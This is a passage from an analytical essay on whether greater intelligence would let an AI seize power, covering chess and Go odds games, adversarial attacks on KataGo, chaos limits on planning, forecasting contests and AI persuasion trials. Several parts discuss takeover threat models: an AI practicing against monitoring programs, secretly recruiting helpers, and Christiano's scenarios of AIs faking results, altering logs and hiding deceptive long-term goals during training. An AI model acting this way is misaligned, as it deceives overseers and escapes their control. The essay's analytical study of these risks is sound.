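The model is also zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss. In reality, trade often benefits both sides, and a company can fall behind its competitors for decades without going bankrupt. Finally, the model has only two players, so it leaves out the possibility that everyone else will unite against the leader.

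### What skill is worth in chess pieces

Chess makes it possible to measure how much skill can make up for a lack of resources. Players' skill has a number, the Elo rating, which predicts results. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An Elo lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The 51% chance of winning each round in the gambler's ruin corresponds to a lead of only 7 points, and the 55% chance to a lead of 35.

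In chess, a player's resources are the pieces. In a game at odds, the stronger player starts without one or more of them. If two players score evenly when one of them starts without a rook, that player's extra skill is worth about a rook.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, has versions trained to start with fewer pieces than their opponents. The project's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 slow games in which Leela started without a rook against people with an average rating of 2166. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. That score of 71% corresponds to a rating of 2321, 155 points above its opponents' average. Leela's developers estimate that a person needs a rating of about 2400, typical of an international master, to break even in slow games against Leela without a rook. When Leela starts without a knight, a less valuable piece, they put the required rating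 at about 2600, typical of a strong grandmaster.

In chess, greater skill kept increasing machines' advantage long after they had overtaken people. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 with equal pieces in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*. In 2025 the program Leela played fast games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at that speed. Leela won 14–2 when it started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). Nakamura managed a draw in an even faster match in which Leela started without its queen, the strongest piece.

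Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports a larger test. Leela started each game without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. The project offered $300 to the first strong player to beat Leela over a series of fast games. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower speed offered, and only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20 to 14. But skill cannot make up for every handicap, since a player with only a king can never win.

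How much material a stronger player can give up also depends on how long the opponent has to think. Without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of about 2909 in games where people had three minutes plus two seconds a move, and at 2321 where they had ninety minutes plus thirty seconds a move. Leela moved quickly in both. The extra time therefore seems to have been worth almost 600 rating points to the humans, a gap at which the weaker player can expect to score only 3%. This estimate is rough because the opponents in the fast games were much stronger players. If time to think matters similarly outside chess, a capable AI would have the greatest advantage when people have to respond quickly.

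Leela's success at odds comes partly from knowledge about people, and not only from calculating further ahead. As a contributor explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the developers have a network play hundreds of thousands of games with a piece missing against another network that imitates people. The first network learns what people tend to get wrong. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that at odds, playing the best move matters much less than keeping up the tension. Kaufman, who works on the project, says that the versions trained this way do far better at odds than normal chess programs, at least against opponents that play like humans.

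Leela has also improved at playing with piece odds. Early in the project, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated Leela's performance in the queen-for-knight game at about 2250 on the rating scale of Lichess, a chess website. By March 2026 the estimate was about 2800, although the earlier figure was for slower games, which favor people.

People have found ways to resist a better planner. In Jerusalem, the five human winners traded pieces until the position was simple enough for their extra material to decide it. They had to play very precisely, and nobody won with an accuracy score below 97%. Drawing was easier. In the online discussion of Nakamura's matches, a player rated about 2080 posted three draws against Leela, which played without a rook. He locked the pawns together so that neither side could make progress, then moved his king back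 and forth. A person who needs only a draw can aim for positions where there is little left to plan. Similarly, people resisting a takeover might need only to keep control of a few essential things, rather than outwit the AI everywhere.

### Weak players who beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, had a two-stone head start in three games against KataGo, the leading open-source program. He lost the first game and won the other two. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 valued the head start at about 17 points of territory (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). A computer estimate gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game (信報財經新聞, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026).

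Shin used the same approach as the human winners in Jerusalem. In the second game he chose an opening that settled much of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up, and he mostly avoided fights. He won by 4.5 points. The conditions also helped him, since he had five hours a game while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not think during his turns. Three games are too few to say exactly what KataGo's skill is worth, but under those conditions it was apparently not worth much more than two stones. Go players used to guess that a top professional would need about three stones against a perfect opponent. If that is right, the returns to skill in Go are close to their maximum.

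A much weaker player can beat KataGo without a head start. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own side of the games. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and that estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

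The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo's search ran to ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour even on a powerful home computer. Yet amateurs beat the attacker and lose to KataGo, so no set of Elo ratings could describe all three.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick from records of the attacker's games. Without any help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top KataGo program online. He even won after giving it nine stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He could do this because he knew about a blind spot. Shin, playing ordinary Go, needed two extra stones to beat KataGo.

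*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested whether KataGo could learn to avoid such traps. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the ring trap to its training, after which the original attacker stopped winning. But a retrained attacker beat a May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when that version searched far more than it needed to for superhuman play.

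Over nine rounds, the researchers then trained KataGo against the latest attacker and trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo. The final attacker still won 42% of games against a version that searched heavily. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% against a version that searched less, but 4% when the defender searched eight times as much. Finally, the team tested whether KataGo's type of network caused the weakness by building a Go program on a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. A retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games.

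These defenses made attacks take more computing power but did not stop them. Learning to resist a known attack took fairly little computing power, and in the arms race the search for new attacks used 18 times as much as the defense. A system can therefore be superhuman on average and still lose to a trick that a beginner could learn to avoid, which weakens the inference that a better thinker will win.

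The attack on KataGo is only limited reassurance for people, however. The attackers found the trick by practicing against a copy of KataGo that never changed. AI developers could look for blind spots in copies of their own systems in the same way, but they might get only one chance to stop an AI that tried to seize control. An AI could also practice against the programs that people use to monitor it, or against imitations of people, as Leela does.

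A contest for control of the world also has no fixed rules. Leela can only make legal chess moves, even when it is missing a rook, while an AI outside a game might be able to steal money or recruit helpers. People have more options too, such as switching off the machine or refusing to deal with it. In chess and Go, both players can see the whole board and know exactly how each move will change it. A planner outside a game has to guess at hidden facts and at the effects of its own actions, and its errors can grow with every step of the plan.

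## How far ahead anyone can plan

How fast prediction errors grow determines how much a better planner gains by looking further ahead. Careful analysis can keep the errors small over a few moves or a few days. Over years, as millions of people react to one another, the errors may grow large enough to ruin any plan, and a brilliant planner may then do no better than a competent one.

### Barak and Edelman's argument

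The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, use this idea to argue against the usual takeover scenario. They accept that AI will far outperform people in many fields, and that someone may build an AI that can carry out plans lasting years. Their argument has five steps:

1. Some work has short-term goals, so people can judge the result on its own merits. Examples are writing a program, designing a bridge and winning a chess game. Leading a company or a country has long-term goals, and nobody can judge a strategy confidently before trying it.
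2. The world is chaotic over long horizons. Small differences grow until the best analysis predicts no better than a simple rule of thumb.
3. Superior analysis therefore pays most in short-term work.
4. AIs with only short-term goals can do that work, so people can have most of AI's benefits without building anything that plans years ahead.
5. An AI that sought control would therefore face people equipped with short-term AI, and would have little advantage over them.

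Their main example for the second step is the weather. Heavy computation greatly improves forecasts for the coming days, but the advantage shrinks for later dates, until a complex model does no better than the seasonal average. They also mention that Swedish chief executives score lower on cognitive tests than doctors do.

One thought experiment compares two ways for a company to use AI. In the first, a human chief executive consults an AI adviser, which simulates the effects of each decision and explains its suggestions in terms that people can check, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. In the second, the AI is the chief executive, and it picks a strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the company sticks with it for years. Similarly, a chess program may give up its queen because it has a good answer to every possible series of replies. The full justification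 for such a move can be an enormous tree of positions. If the company's strategy were justified in the same way, the board would have to trust the AI blindly.

Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies would work outside games. Suppose a strategy has 20 steps and the AI has a 90% chance of predicting each one correctly, independently of the others. The whole strategy would then work only 12% of the time. But if the AI could reach 99% per step, the strategy would work 82% of the time. Better prediction helps long plans more than short ones, so the argument depends on chaos limiting how much prediction can improve.

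### A thousandfold improvement buys ten periods

In a chaotic system, errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's starting error is *e*, the error doubles every period, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches *E*. After *n* periods the error is *e* × 2^n, so the forecast stays useful for

n = log₂(E / e)

periods. Measuring a thousand times more precisely divides *e* by 1,000, which adds log₂(1,000), or about ten, periods. The table compares this with a system whose error grows steadily, by the size of the starting error each period, like that of a clock that runs slightly fast. In both cases the forecast becomes useless at an error of 1,000 units.

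| Starting error | Useful periods if the error doubles | Useful periods if the error grows steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 1 million |
| 0.000001 | 30 | 1 billion |

When a forecast's error doubles every period, each thousandfold gain in precision lets the forecaster predict about ten periods further ahead, however much harder that gain was to achieve than the last. If the error grew by a fixed amount each period instead, a thousandfold gain would let the forecaster predict a thousand times further ahead.

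Ten doubling periods last only 20 days in a system where errors double every two days, but 20 years in one where they double every two years, which could be plenty of time to outmaneuver everyone else. Nobody knows the doubling time for politics or business, and it surely varies from question to question. A country's population ten years from now is much easier to predict than its government.

Chaos also lets small actions have large effects. If the effect of a push doubles every period, it is about a thousand times larger after ten periods. A planner that could predict ten periods further ahead than its rivals might therefore get what it wanted with a push a thousand times smaller, which they would be less likely to notice.

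### Steering instead of predicting

A planner that can correct its course doesn't need to foresee everything. Suppose a car is one millimeter off its line and the error doubles every second. With no corrections, the car is about a kilometer off after 20 seconds. A driver who measures the error to the nearest millimeter and corrects it every second stays within about two millimeters. A machine that measured a thousand times more precisely could predict the car's path only ten seconds further ahead, but by correcting every second it would keep the car a thousand times closer to the line, however long the journey lasted.

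Correcting a plan along the way works only if the planner can see how things are going and act in time. An AI planning a secret takeover could not rehearse the last step, and each correction might reveal the plan. People could also change their plans in response. Each of their changes would be a short-term decision, which Barak and Edelman would expect people using short-term AI to make well.

Since resources help with almost any goal, a planner can also gather them without knowing which future it will face.

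Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, made a related objection in a comment on the essay. Weather stays within a limited range, which is why forecasts for distant dates use an average. Wealth and technology have kept growing and are still far from any ceiling, so they have no such average. For example, money multiplies 117-fold in 50 years at 10% annual growth, but only 29-fold at 7%. The investor earning 10% ends up four times as rich without having predicted anything 50 years ahead.

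Barak replied that the future has a predictable part, which simple rules capture well, and a chaotic part, which is noise in the long run. Kosoy answered that the world contains processes at many speeds, and a planner can start from the slow ones and work backward to what it should do today. The investment example fits both views. If the extra 3% a year comes from better everyday decisions, people with good short-term AI could earn it too.

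It is less clear that people with AI could keep up with an AI on its own. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that a person working with a chess program could consistently beat a program alone in the 1990s and 2000s. Programs have since become so strong that the person presumably adds nothing. Kosoy also doubted that people could give short-term AIs precise enough instructions. It is fairly easy to check whether an attack on a computer works, but much harder to check that defenses against a biological attack are foolproof.

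AIs that plan further ahead might also spread without a large advantage. Another commenter suggested that almost everyone might still choose them if the extra planning were worth only as much as 50% more computing power, and companies have adopted riskier technology for smaller gains.

### Long aims from short training

The fifth step also assumes that AIs with short-term goals would stay on people's side. Barak and Edelman give two reasons to expect that most AIs will have only short-term goals. The first is that it is hard to train AIs to pursue long-term goals. In reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for good results, an AI that gets its reward only at the end of a task learns little from attempts that fail along the way. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, 36% of attempts get through 20 steps but only 0.6% get through 100.

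The other reason is that an AI trained on short tasks isn't rewarded for doing worse on one task to do better on the next. GPT-3, an early language model, learned by predicting the next word of human text. Once a text has repeated the word "blah" ten times, the next "blah" is easy to predict. A model that maximized its total score on its own writing would therefore accept a few bad predictions to start the repetition, then write "blah" forever. GPT-3 did not do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

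Paul Christiano described two ways long-term goals could arise anyway. In the first, a company rewards an AI for code that gets good results. This also rewards code that fakes them, for example by altering logs or deleting users' complaints. When the company discovers such tricks weeks later, it trains the AI not to use them. The AI may become honest, or it may learn to use only tricks that nobody will ever discover, which requires it to care about what happens much later. Christiano made a "wild" guess of 40% that this would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

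In the second, an AI happens to acquire a long-term goal during training. Whatever the goal is, the AI can protect it by scoring well, because a low score would lead training to change the goal. Training therefore cannot easily distinguish this AI from one whose only goal is a high score. Christiano estimated about a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem that simple fixes would not solve.

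Edelman replied that a deceptive AI would be like a dishonest employee, which companies already spend heavily to avoid. He also thought that such deception would have to arise almost every time to refute the essay, because otherwise people could rely on the AIs that were not deceptive. Christiano agreed that occasional deception would be much better, but pointed out that developers might be unable to tell which AIs were deceptive. His point seems to answer Edelman only partly, since even unreliable AIs could help people if they did not all conspire, but it does mean that people could not simply count their AI assistants as allies.

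### Is human forecasting near its limit?

Chaos limits how well anyone can predict, but that alone doesn't show how close people are to the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are close to it in many areas. They argue that trained people forecasting world events have little error left beyond irreducible error, which no amount of skill can remove. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

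A common measure of error, the Brier score, shows what this means. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event's true probability is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the average score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can remove only the second part, the error from misjudging the probability. For an event with a true probability of 70%, a perfect forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 60% averages 0.22. Almost all of the error is irreducible, so even a large improvement in skill would barely change the score.

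The "true" probability of an event, and therefore the error a forecaster can't eliminate, depends on what the forecaster can know. Suppose the events that seem 70% likely are really an equal mix of events with a 90% chance and events with a 50% chance. A forecaster who could tell the two kinds apart would have an average Brier score of 0.17 instead of 0.21.

The AI Futures Project accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason why humans should already be at the limit. It argues that in 1980 people would have placed the limit at the level of professional pundits. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", ordinary people with exceptional records, and later teams and better ways of combining forecasts improved on individuals. Evolution also never selected people for making accurate probability forecasts. The group concedes that forecasting is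 a well-chosen example, and more likely to be near its limit than energy generation. These past improvements show that earlier estimates of the limit were too low, but they don't show how much improvement remains.

### AI against expert forecasters in 2026

The forecasting website Metaculus runs regular contests between AI forecasting bots and professional forecasters with strong records. Typical questions in its spring 2026 contest were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.935).

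For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. The last column of the table shows each average as a single forecast.

| Contest | Bot team's average score against professionals | Bots' forecast if the professionals said 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
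| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

Individual professionals kept a clearer lead. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer contest, though professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots did not help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

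Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to the public. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot came third in the spring. On August 20, partway through the summer cup, a bot led with 661 points to the best human's 621. In September an AI won the cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

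The other main test is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (*p* = 0.41). Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events. By August it led on those questions by 76.6 to 75.6, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50.

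Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison relies on human scores from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions quickly and alone, though they do best in teams. People and AIs answered different questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty, but it acknowledges that the adjustment grows less reliable over time. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

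Forecasters on ForecastBench also see the market's price before they answer market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that repeating this price would score 70.9. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The institute's baseline models scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't, barely better than always saying 50%.

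If markets, superforecasters and the best AI all perform about equally well, it may be because they are all close to the limit of what can be predicted, or because they all start from the same market price. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that forecasting scores have no absolute scale, because they depend on how hard the questions are. So we can't tell from a tie how much error anyone could still remove.

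So far, the results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since AI has matched expert teams but not clearly beaten them. But the results would look the same if AI had only just reached the human level and were still improving. The bots closed most of a 20-point gap in about a year, and a few more contests should show whether they stop at the human level.

Even a clear AI victory on ForecastBench would be weak evidence about plans that last for years, because most of its questions with known answers have short horizons, as Good Judgment notes. Planners also need to forecast what would happen if they took a particular action. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse at conditional questions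 than top superforecasters.

The institute is now studying forecasts of cause and effect in Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it from there many times, which nobody can do with a real election. Forecasters also do poorly at predicting AI progress. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its speed every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year.

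### Chollet's claim and Smith's answer

The AI researcher François Chollet, who designs tests of AI's abilities, argued in March 2026 that intelligence itself, like forecasting, has a limit. He described intelligence as a conversion ratio that measures how efficiently a mind turns information into useful results. On this view, the ratio has a best possible value, so making a mind more intelligent is like making a ball rounder, where further polishing achieves little once the ball is nearly round. Chollet thinks the smartest people are already fairly close to this optimum.

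If people reached 80% of the best possible ratio, for example, no machine could get more than 1.25 times as much out of the same information. Chollet accepts that machines have more speed and memory, but argues that people can get much of the same benefit from computers and other tools. His claim is hard to test because whenever an AI outperforms people, as chess programs do, he could credit its speed and memory instead of its intelligence.

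The economics writer Noah Smith had suggested a similar limit a year earlier. But he argues that AI could greatly increase productivity even if Chollet is right. One reason is that companies can build more data centers and robots whenever they have the money, while the number of human minds depends on birth rates. A million copies of a human-level researcher would still do a great deal of research.

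Smith's second reason is that an AI could handle detail quickly. The company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that on one the size of Germany, the highest bump would be a millimeter tall. According to Smith, nobody at Zeiss could write down how to do this, because the knowledge consists of countless small techniques spread among its employees. An AI connected to cameras and sensors throughout a factory could pick up such techniques by following all the employees at once, without having to be cleverer than they are. It could then quickly suggest improvements, though many would fail.

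These advantages come from more thinking rather than better thinking, so they do not show that returns to intelligence are high in the strict sense. They could still shorten timelines for transformative impact, and they could matter in a conflict, since the people who played chess against Leela did far better when they had more time to think.

Smith's third reason challenges the limit more directly. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human language, with little success, but language models learned to write fluently without anyone discovering such rules. Smith suspects that economies, societies and turbulent air may also follow patterns too complicated for a person to grasp but not truly chaotic. If so, some of the error that looks irreducible today is irreducible only for people. An AI that had found such patterns in world events should beat superforecasters and markets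 by a clear margin, and none has yet.

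## Whether intelligence gives power over people

An AI that cannot predict events better than the markets might still achieve its goals by persuading people to help it. They could give it money, secrets and physical labor, even if it had no robots. Bostrom therefore counted social manipulation among the six superpowers an AI might have. Barak and Edelman are skeptical, pointing out that people are far more intelligent than dogs but still struggle to persuade a dog to give up a bone.

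Narayanan and Kapoor predict only that AI will do no better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think most tests of AI persuasion leave out self-interest. In one set of tests they discuss, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. Others could give a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity anyway. Neither result would be strong evidence of whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

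### AI against champion debaters

The largest trials measured opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports trials in which 76,977 adults in the UK each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat of about nine minutes, in which the model argued for one side. On average, the conversations moved opinions 9.4 points toward the model's side, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move them 15.9 points.

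Larger models were more persuasive, but the returns diminished sharply. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. At that rate, doubling a 10-point effect would take about two million times as much computing power. How developers refined a model after its main training could matter more, since two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in this respect were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

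The most effective instruction told models to offer plenty of facts and evidence, but it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under others.

These trials had no human persuaders. Earlier comparisons of AI with people had mixed results, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to the context of each study. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues matched AI against much stronger human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026).

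The opponents included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which topics to argue, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most returned for a second attempt after two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practiced against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The researchers also ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public to find the most persuasive, and hired professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

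The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

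None of the 275 debaters and members of the public was reliably more persuasive than the AI was on average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a person. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that trained people are close to the limit in persuasion. That now looks wrong, at least for changing opinions by text, since the AI shifted people's opinions about 50% more than elite debaters did.

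Most of this advantage seems to come from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims closely correlated with persuasiveness for both people and AI. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and participants mostly couldn't tell.

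As with Smith's robots and data centers, the AI gained more from producing a lot than from thinking better. In spoken conversation, it would have to slow down to a pace people could follow, and would probably lose much of its lead. But matching some of the world's best debaters per word is still impressive, and speed is a real advantage because so much political argument now happens in text.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An AI that relied on changing people's minds would have to keep talking to them. That may not be difficult, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, though few of them choose to spend 15 minutes arguing about policy.

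### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's answer in a survey is easier than getting them to do something. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested both, with 14,779 adults in the UK. An AI tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition, on an issue such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, with their own name and email address. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

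The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions did not collect the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, arguing from facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The AI was therefore often prompting sympathetic people to do something easy, which is very different from getting reluctant people to do something difficult.

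Persuading people to give money is a slightly harder test. In the last of the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the AI with canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When participants faced a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the £20 tests applies here too, because participants could lose at most £1 and the money went to a good cause.

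*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 888 people were paid for correct answers to two-choice quiz questions. Most of them answered while chatting with a partner, either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The partner tried to steer them toward the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human partners earned money when they succeeded.

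When the partner argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46% of the time if the partner was Claude and 35% if it was a person. Those who chose it were unknowingly acting against their own interests, as victims of most fraud do. But the human persuaders were ordinary members of the public, so the experiment does not test the prediction about trained people. Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz, apparently because people learned that it was unreliable. An AI that needs someone's help for months would have to protect its reputation, as people do.

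The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the evidence is already proving Narayanan and Kapoor wrong. It cites a 2025 trial in which GPT-4 debated people one-on-one and was usually more persuasive than a human opponent when it had personal information about the other side. It also cites several deaths by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, and a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II after talking to one. The debate trial measured only opinions. The other cases are a reason to take the danger to vulnerable people seriously, but they don't show that the AI was more persuasive than a skilled person would have been, since cult leaders and extremist recruiters have also talked people into dying or killing.

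Even so, an AI could be dangerous without being more persuasive than a cult leader, because it can talk to far more people. Suppose one person in 10,000 would agree to do something illegal and dangerous for an AI. A human recruiter who approached ten people a day would need almost three years to find one. An AI that approached a million people at once would find 100, but if one in a thousand of the 999,900 who refused told the police, the police would receive about 1,000 warnings. To recruit in secret, the AI would have to be good at picking the right people, which tests of average persuasiveness do not measure.

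Opponents can also use persuasive AI. If both sides in an election have equally good systems, much of the advantage cancels out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build these systems could then gain power, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for. In the near term, persuasive AI may therefore give more power to the people who control it than to the AI itself.

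### How clever are the people in charge?

If intelligence were the main source of power over people, the most powerful people should be among the most intelligent. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone replied that this definition would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted that he had more or less defined intelligence as power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most intelligent people are often physicists, who do not run the world.

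Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to work together. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate, and would lose most of that power on leaving office while being just as intelligent. Patel considers games like Go and Diplomacy misleading evidence, because their designers set out to reward strategic reasoning. He accepts that an AI could have a politician's drive and skills, but doubts that training on valuable tasks such as coding, which is mostly what developers do, would produce those skills.

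Swedish military records provide a check on part of this argument. Sweden tested nearly all its young men at about 18, before they had careers. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) links the results for men born between 1951 and 1980 to their later occupations. The cognitive test resembled an IQ test and was scored from 1 to 9. About 20% of men scored 5, and the top 4% scored 9. A psychologist also interviewed the men who scored at least 5 and rated their leadership potential on the same scale, looking for social maturity, persistence, initiative and emotional stability.

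| Occupation in 2011 | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Average earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |

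Doctors' cognitive scores are 0.7 points higher than those of the chief executives of large companies, equivalent to about 5 IQ points, but doctors earn only a third as much. Academic economists have one of the highest cognitive scores in the table and the lowest leadership score. Barak and Edelman use these figures to argue that societies do not choose leaders for their intellect.

The same data show that intelligence helps. The average man scores about 5, so every group in the table is above average. Scores rise with rank, from 5.5 for unsuccessful candidates for local councils to 5.9 for councilors, 6.2 for mayors and 6.4 for members of parliament. Family background does not explain most of this, because elected politicians' lead over their own siblings is 70% as large as their lead over the general population.

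Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2015), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, used the same tests to study 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom ran companies. At the largest companies, those with assets of more than 10 billion kronor, chief executives had an average cognitive score of 7.2, close to the 7.5 for doctors and slightly above the 7.1 for engineers. The typical executive in this group was in the top 17% for cognitive ability and the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, personality and height.

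Yet more than a hundred times as many managers had better combinations of these traits but did not get such a job during the seven years of the study. The chief executives of the largest companies earned about 13 times as much as the average man, and the three traits explained only about a tenth of the difference. Personality was the best predictor of who became a chief executive, with almost twice the weight of cognitive ability.

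Patel suggests that extreme power may have even less to do with abstract intelligence than with height. The executives of Sweden's largest companies do not fit this pattern. They were about two-thirds of a standard deviation taller than the average man, but about a full standard deviation higher in cognitive ability. (Running a large company is still some way from ruling a country, and nobody has comparable scores for dictators.)

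### Would the pattern hold for AI?

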